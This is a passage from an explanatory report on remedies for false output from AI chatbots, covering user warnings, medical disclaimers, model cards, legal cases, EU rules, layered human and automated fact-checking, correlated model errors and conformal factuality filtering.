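*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual one-line warning with cards that each explained one risk and gave an example. All 500 participants then viewed the same five health conversations. People who had read the cards trusted AI less for health information, averaging 2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only the usual warning. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks.

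The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence was slightly lower with the cards (3.85 against 3.97), but the difference could be due to chance. The cards were associated with higher confidence among people who knew more about AI and lower confidence among people who enjoy analytical thinking less.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people could tell good answers from bad ones, so trust may have fallen in both. Every group saw a warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the usual line had any effect. The cards also stayed on screen for at least five seconds and asked for a response. If a company showed them before every health question, many people would probably click past them.

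Telling users where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which descriptions of an AI system's typical errors helped people catch more of them on three kinds of task. A chatbot answering a question about voting, for instance, could warn that it often gives outdated deadlines. Readers would see that warning only where it was relevant, and they would know what to check.

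### Does the effect last, and do people check?

All of these experiments took place in a single session. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* raises the possibility of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded, but does not test for it. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a user who checks every answer, as the warning advises, will find nothing wrong in 19 checks out of 20. The experiments probably overstate a warning's effect on people who have seen it many times.

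Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues usable answers to an open question about checking AI output, 75% said they checked it at least sometimes. About one in nine said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Checking only in those cases would miss plausible errors, for which a warning is most needed. Pew found that people rarely click the links in Google's AI summaries, which suggests that checking is much rarer in practice than people report, although they can also check in other ways.

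People in the survey preferred advice to "double-check" or "verify" over statements that AI makes mistakes, and some asked how they were supposed to check. Kelley and colleagues recommend against vague, repeated warnings. Three of the five researchers work for Google, which has an interest in not reminding users of mistakes too often, but their recommendation is consistent with the experiments.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

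A model can also write a warning into the answer itself. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer made clear that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The average share of answers with one fell every year:

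| Models released in | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the decline also appears within OpenAI's products. GPT-4 included a disclaimer in 16.5% of its answers and GPT-4.5 in none.

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of medical images, such as mammograms and X-rays, for which AI models included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure seems to leave out Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included a disclaimer for 26 to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. With Gemini included, the average for the four 2025 models is about 10%, so the fall is still large.

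The researchers did not count advice to consult a doctor, so these figures don't show that models stopped giving it. They also used the developers' APIs, so they would not have seen any fixed warning that an app displays below the conversation.

The older disclaimers could have informed readers because they varied from answer to answer, but they varied more with the subject than with the danger of a mistake. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health and in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, the category that would cover a question about isotretinoin. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. The adaptation is the more valuable part of the proposal, since without it the disclaimer would soon become another line that is the same in every answer.

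### Model cards and system cards

Developers publish much more about their models' limits than the short warning under a chat window. Much of it follows a format from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018; conference version 2019). The paper proposed a standard document to accompany each model, so that developers, policymakers and potential users could compare models on fairness and inclusion as well as the usual performance measures. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the format's nine headings, which include the model's intended use, the data used to test it, and caveats and recommendations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards apply the same idea to today's chatbots, at much greater length.

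Many developers don't fill in the section of a model card that covers bias, risks and limitations. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which only 17.4% of model cards had this section completed.

Mostly specialists read these documents. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* relays a concern that the cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model's output affects. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 cards, found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. Someone who downloads a model is usually a developer, so this is little evidence of how the cards affect people who open ChatGPT to ask about a medicine.

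A system card can still help those people indirectly, because journalists and commentators report on the cards and organisations can consult them before choosing a product. But the cards don't show how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use, which some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents wanted to know.

### Are developers becoming more open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on users. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports an average score of 37 in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average rose to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40.

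Some of the fall may reflect a harder test and a different group of companies, because the 2025 edition added new criteria and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, which shows that a company can disclose far more than most do.

The index's detailed findings are more directly relevant to false output. Companies tend to publish the results of tests of capabilities and risks, but they say less about their methods, involve few outsiders and often don't report whether test questions also appeared in the training data. As a result, outsiders can't reproduce the published results. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored near the middle. According to the index, this is because large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain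 little from a high one.

Disclosure fell as more people came to depend on these products. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*, which Kelley and colleagues quote, describes AI adoption as "spreading at historic speed".

### What a warning is worth in court

OpenAI's warnings helped it win a defamation case in the US state of Georgia. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it produced a false summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the summary as fact.

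Other circumstances favoured OpenAI. The journalist soon found that the accusation was false and never published it, and Walters could not show that it had harmed him. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) argued that a disclaimer affects defamation liability only if it leads the user to understand that the output is untrue. It added that an effective warning may increase the liability of a user who repeats the statement, because they knew it might be false. *Walters v. OpenAI* is consistent with this reasoning, but it doesn't settle what happens when a reader ignores the warning and believes the accusation.

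In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, which the airline's rules didn't allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. As Blanchard and colleagues recount, a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline responsible, even though the correct rule appeared elsewhere on its website. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$800.

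The journalist had reasons to doubt what he read about a third party, whereas Moffatt was a customer who asked a company about its own rules and acted on the reply. The airline did not give the tribunal the contract terms that might have protected it, so the case doesn't show whether a prominent warning would have helped, though it does suggest that correct information on another page is a weak defence.

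A company's advertising can also contradict its warnings. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a campaign against deceptive claims about AI. Blanchard and colleagues cite its case against DoNotPay, which paid $193,000 after marketing a chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer.

US states are now making a related argument against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. If the courts agree with the states, a warning about possible mistakes may matter much less than the overall impression a company gives of its product.

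### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains duties on both testing and transparency, but lawmakers have postponed some of them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 29 June 2026 as the date on which they adopted the changes, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that these were in force by the end of July. As of December 2026, the main duties that bear on chatbots and other AI systems are:

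| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models document them, including their limitations | August 2025 |
| Developers of the most powerful models also test for and reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks | August 2025 |
| Providers make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system | August 2026 |
| Providers mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read | August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
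| Systems for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, meet standards that include accuracy | 2 December 2027 |

The postponed date for older systems in the fourth row comes from Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the other transparency duties, such as the one in the third row, were not postponed.

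No duty now in force requires a chatbot's ordinary answers to be true. Documentation of a model's limits goes to regulators and to companies that build on the model, not to the public. The high-risk rules, which do not apply yet, come closest. They require an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the instructions for use must state, but they would not cover most everyday questions to a chatbot.

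The marking rule discloses where a text came from, not whether it is correct, and knowing the source may not change how readers judge the text. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans were shown AI-written messages about public policy. The messages shifted opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI model had written the messages did not significantly change that shift or how accurate people thought the messages were.

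Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, requires accuracy, but only for personal data. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and OpenAI said it could not correct the error. In March 2025, noyb filed another on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children.

OpenAI's warnings are a weaker defence under the GDPR than they were in Georgia. A task force of European data protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that telling users about unreliable output helps prevent misunderstandings but is not enough to comply with the accuracy principle. The GDPR also gives people a right to have false data about them corrected, whether or not anyone believed the data.

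## How many errors remain when the remedies are combined?

A warning leaves every error in place, and the other remedies each miss some, so organisations often use several in sequence. A typical system first decides whether to answer. If it answers, a checker compares the claims with evidence, and the system deletes or corrects those that fail. A person reviews doubtful claims, and the reader sees a note about any remaining doubt.

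In the biography of Ingrid Solberg, the invented glaciologist, the checker finds her correct birth year in a museum biography, so the system changes 1948 to 1946. The checker finds nothing about her medal, so a researcher confirms it in the institute's printed yearbook. If nobody has time for that, the system can label the claim "no source found" instead of deleting a true statement.

### The arithmetic of two checks

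Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 false claims. An automated checker misses 20% of them, which leaves 200. A human reviewer who sees every claim misses 30%. If the two sets of misses are independent, the reviewer misses 30% of those 200, and 60 false claims remain. But if the reviewer trusts the checker's approval and misses 90% of the false claims it passed, 180 remain.

errors left = false claims × checker's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate on what the checker missed

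| Checker misses | Reviewer misses, of those | False claims left |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 60 |
| 20% | 90% | 180 |
| 10% | 90% | 90 |

In the last row, the checker is twice as good, but more errors remain than when the original checker is combined with an independent reviewer. So independence can matter as much as the accuracy of each check.

Testing the reviewer separately would not reveal the problem. A reviewer who misses 180 of the 200 false claims the checker passed, and 120 of the 800 it flagged, still misses 30% overall. An organisation has to measure how many of the errors the checker missed are caught by the reviewer. If the reviewer sees only flagged claims, all 200 remain.

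### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using a second company's model is the easiest way to seek independent errors, but it provides less independence than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

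Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, much as a fact-checker compares a claim with evidence. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, the best single model 71.8%, and a simulated panel of independent judges about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

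Kohli took the most common label among 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings, and panels may do better on clear-cut claims.

Giving an AI reviewer different evidence may help more than using a different model. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI-written drafts containing planted errors and could look up a limited number of facts. It caught a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. Real errors may be harder to recognise than planted ones, but a record gives the reviewer evidence beyond what it and the writing model learned in training.

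### Doctors and models

Doctors and models tend to make different errors. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five models, including GPT-4. Neither group saw the other's answers, and software combined the diagnoses. Adding one physician's diagnoses to a model's improved accuracy for all five models, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician.

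The physicians' and models' misses still weren't fully independent, because some cases are hard for both. A physician failed to list the right diagnosis in 49% of all cases, but in 62 to 70% of the cases that a given model missed. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most of the physicians misdiagnosed the same 4 of 40 cases. After the physicians saw the model's answers, 3 such cases remained.

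Zöller and colleagues also found that a group of five models usually did as well as its best member or better, which seems to conflict with Kohli's result. The results probably differ because diagnosis is open-ended. With thousands of possible diagnoses, models that are wrong are less likely to agree on the same answer than when they choose among three labels.

Combining judgements works less well when one side sees the other's answer too early. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 doctors. The doctors scored 75% on diagnostic cases without AI, 82% when they consulted a customised GPT-4 after answering, and 85% when they consulted it first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either combination. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two other trials in which doctors with AI did not reliably beat the AI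 alone.

One problem was that the AI's answers also came to depend on the doctor's. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers, but its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found that a misleading opinion from a doctor reduced models' chance of listing the right diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average, and by 29.8 for GPT-4o.

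Software can prevent this by getting the AI's answer before showing it the doctor's. The doctor can likewise record a judgement before seeing the AI's. But doctors in the trial chose better diagnoses and next steps when they saw the AI's answer first, so having them judge first may not be the most accurate order. Two independent opinions help only if someone weighs them well, and a doctor who is less accurate than the AI may give its answer too little weight.

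When people can choose, they often read the AI's assessment of a claim before making their own, so the two judgments are not independent. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a small study of people checking articles based on data, 13 of 22 participants worked in this order.

### Sending only doubtful claims to people

The best measurements of combined fact-checking come from a Google DeepMind paper, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers that skilled raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence in a verdict was the share of runs that agreed on it. For the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or less, the researchers replaced the checker's verdict with the majority verdict of people recruited online.

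| Who judged the sentences | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with people judging the doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also shown the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The last combination cut the number of wrong verdicts from about 236 to 167. Roughly 125 of the remaining errors were on sentences that no person reviewed because the AI was confident, so better reviewers could not have fixed them. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the 62% cutoff from among those that worked best on these same sentences.

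The reviewers' accuracy depended heavily on what they saw. When they saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better than unaided reviewers where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong, a clear case of automation bias. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they could use the AI's research and still reach their own verdict. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, without lowering it where the AI was wrong.

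That benefit did not last. By a later round, the reviewers were practised, and their accuracy when working alone had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An organisation that uses such a system would need to test it again as its reviewers gain experience.

### Conformal factuality

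A system can also delete doubtful claims automatically, if it has a good way to choose the cutoff. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose it so that a stated share of answers, such as 80%, will contain no false claim:

1. Collect questions like those users will ask, have the model answer them, and have people label every claim true or false.
2. Score each claim by how likely it is to be true. One good score comes from having the model write five more answers and counting how many contain the claim.
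3. For each labelled answer, find its safe cutoff, the lowest one at which every claim left is true.
4. Sort the n safe cutoffs from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of answers with an error.
5. In new answers, delete every claim that scores below this cutoff.

With 99 labelled answers and α = 0.2, the system uses the 80th cutoff. A new answer also has a safe cutoff, but it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its safe cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the cutoff in use, in which case every remaining claim is true.

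The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the system has to delete more. Suppose that over a fifth of the labelled answers contain a false claim that the model repeats every time. Those claims get the top score, so the cutoff has to rise above that score, and every new answer comes out empty, which counts as correct.

In tests on GPT-4's biographies, deleting about half the claims raised the share of biographies without a false claim from between 25 and 30% to about 80%. One biography, of the Romanian activist Zamfir Arbore, kept little more than his dates, region and occupation. For answers to questions from Google searches, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share without errors by about 15 percentage points.

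The 80% target is an average over all questions, so a system could meet it with 95% on famous people and 65% on obscure ones. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) addresses this by enforcing the target separately for each group of questions.

The method also assumes that future questions and answers resemble the labelled ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set cutoffs using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to another model's answers. The share of answers without errors could then fall below the target, most sharply in mathematics. It also fell when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the labelled examples could restore the target share, but many more answers then came out empty.

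The same model can stop meeting the target if its settings change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports this for eight small models after changes to their randomness or to the compression of their internal numbers. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks would have to keep labelling new examples. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts the method for a change in the kind of question.

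Other recent work tries to make the remaining text more useful. In a calculation, a correct step makes little sense if the system has deleted the step before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore accounts for which claims depend on others. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that deleting claims often leaves an incomplete answer, and that using a language model to smooth it over can introduce new errors. It instead calibrates how the model generates whole answers, so that nothing has to be deleted afterwards.

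### What each extra layer costs

Each layer can also withhold true information. If two checkers make independent errors and each wrongly flags 5% of true claims, a system that deletes whatever either one flags loses nearly 10% of the true claims. Under this rule, independent checkers miss fewer false claims than checkers that tend to make the same mistakes, but they also delete more true ones. Deleting only what both checkers flag would keep nearly all the true claims. However, if the checkers miss 20% and 30% of false claims, it would let through 440 of every 1,000 false claims, compared with 60 when either flag is enough for deletion.

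Adding a second remedy may help little if the first already works. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain with software that blocks poorly supported answers. On 50 questions, the instruction alone eliminated GPT-4o's hallucinations, while the software alone left them at 18%. The combination did no better than the instruction, and it withheld an answer to one of the ten answerable questions. The software was more useful with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. When that model had no evidence, it abstained as instructed on only 62 of 100 questions, and the software blocked its answers to the rest.

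Human review takes far more time. Jain and colleagues' reviewers made about 15 judgements an hour with the AI's evidence. At about six judgements per sentence, the 280 doubtful sentences would take more than 110 hours. The combined system got about 69 more sentences right than the AI alone, so each extra correct verdict would take roughly an hour and a half of review. For automated scoring, Chen and colleagues found that a small model trained to compare texts filtered claims about as well as a large language model, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

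Whether a layer is worth the effort depends on the harm it prevents. A minute of human review per answer would rarely be worthwhile for film trivia, but it could be for advice about medicines.

For casual chat, the best combination is probably a model that abstains when it is unsure, a quick automated check and a visible source for anyone who wants to look further. Deleting a doubtful detail does little harm, and a user may not want to wait even ten seconds for a better answer.

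Medical advice justifies a slower system, but the price of a service still limits how much a person can check. Bruce reports that Nolla Health's AI prescriptions for acne in Utah start at $4.99 a month. If a physician's time costs $120 an hour, that pays for about two and a half minutes of review each month. Brief or occasional review is easier to defend here than for open-ended advice, partly because Nolla offers a limited list of treatments.

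Deletion is also riskier in medicine. Suppose an answer tells a woman who may be pregnant to stop taking isotretinoin at once, and the checker finds no page that supports those exact words. A system that deletes unsupported claims would remove the most important sentence. A safer system would send the claim to a pharmacist and tell her straight away how to reach one herself.
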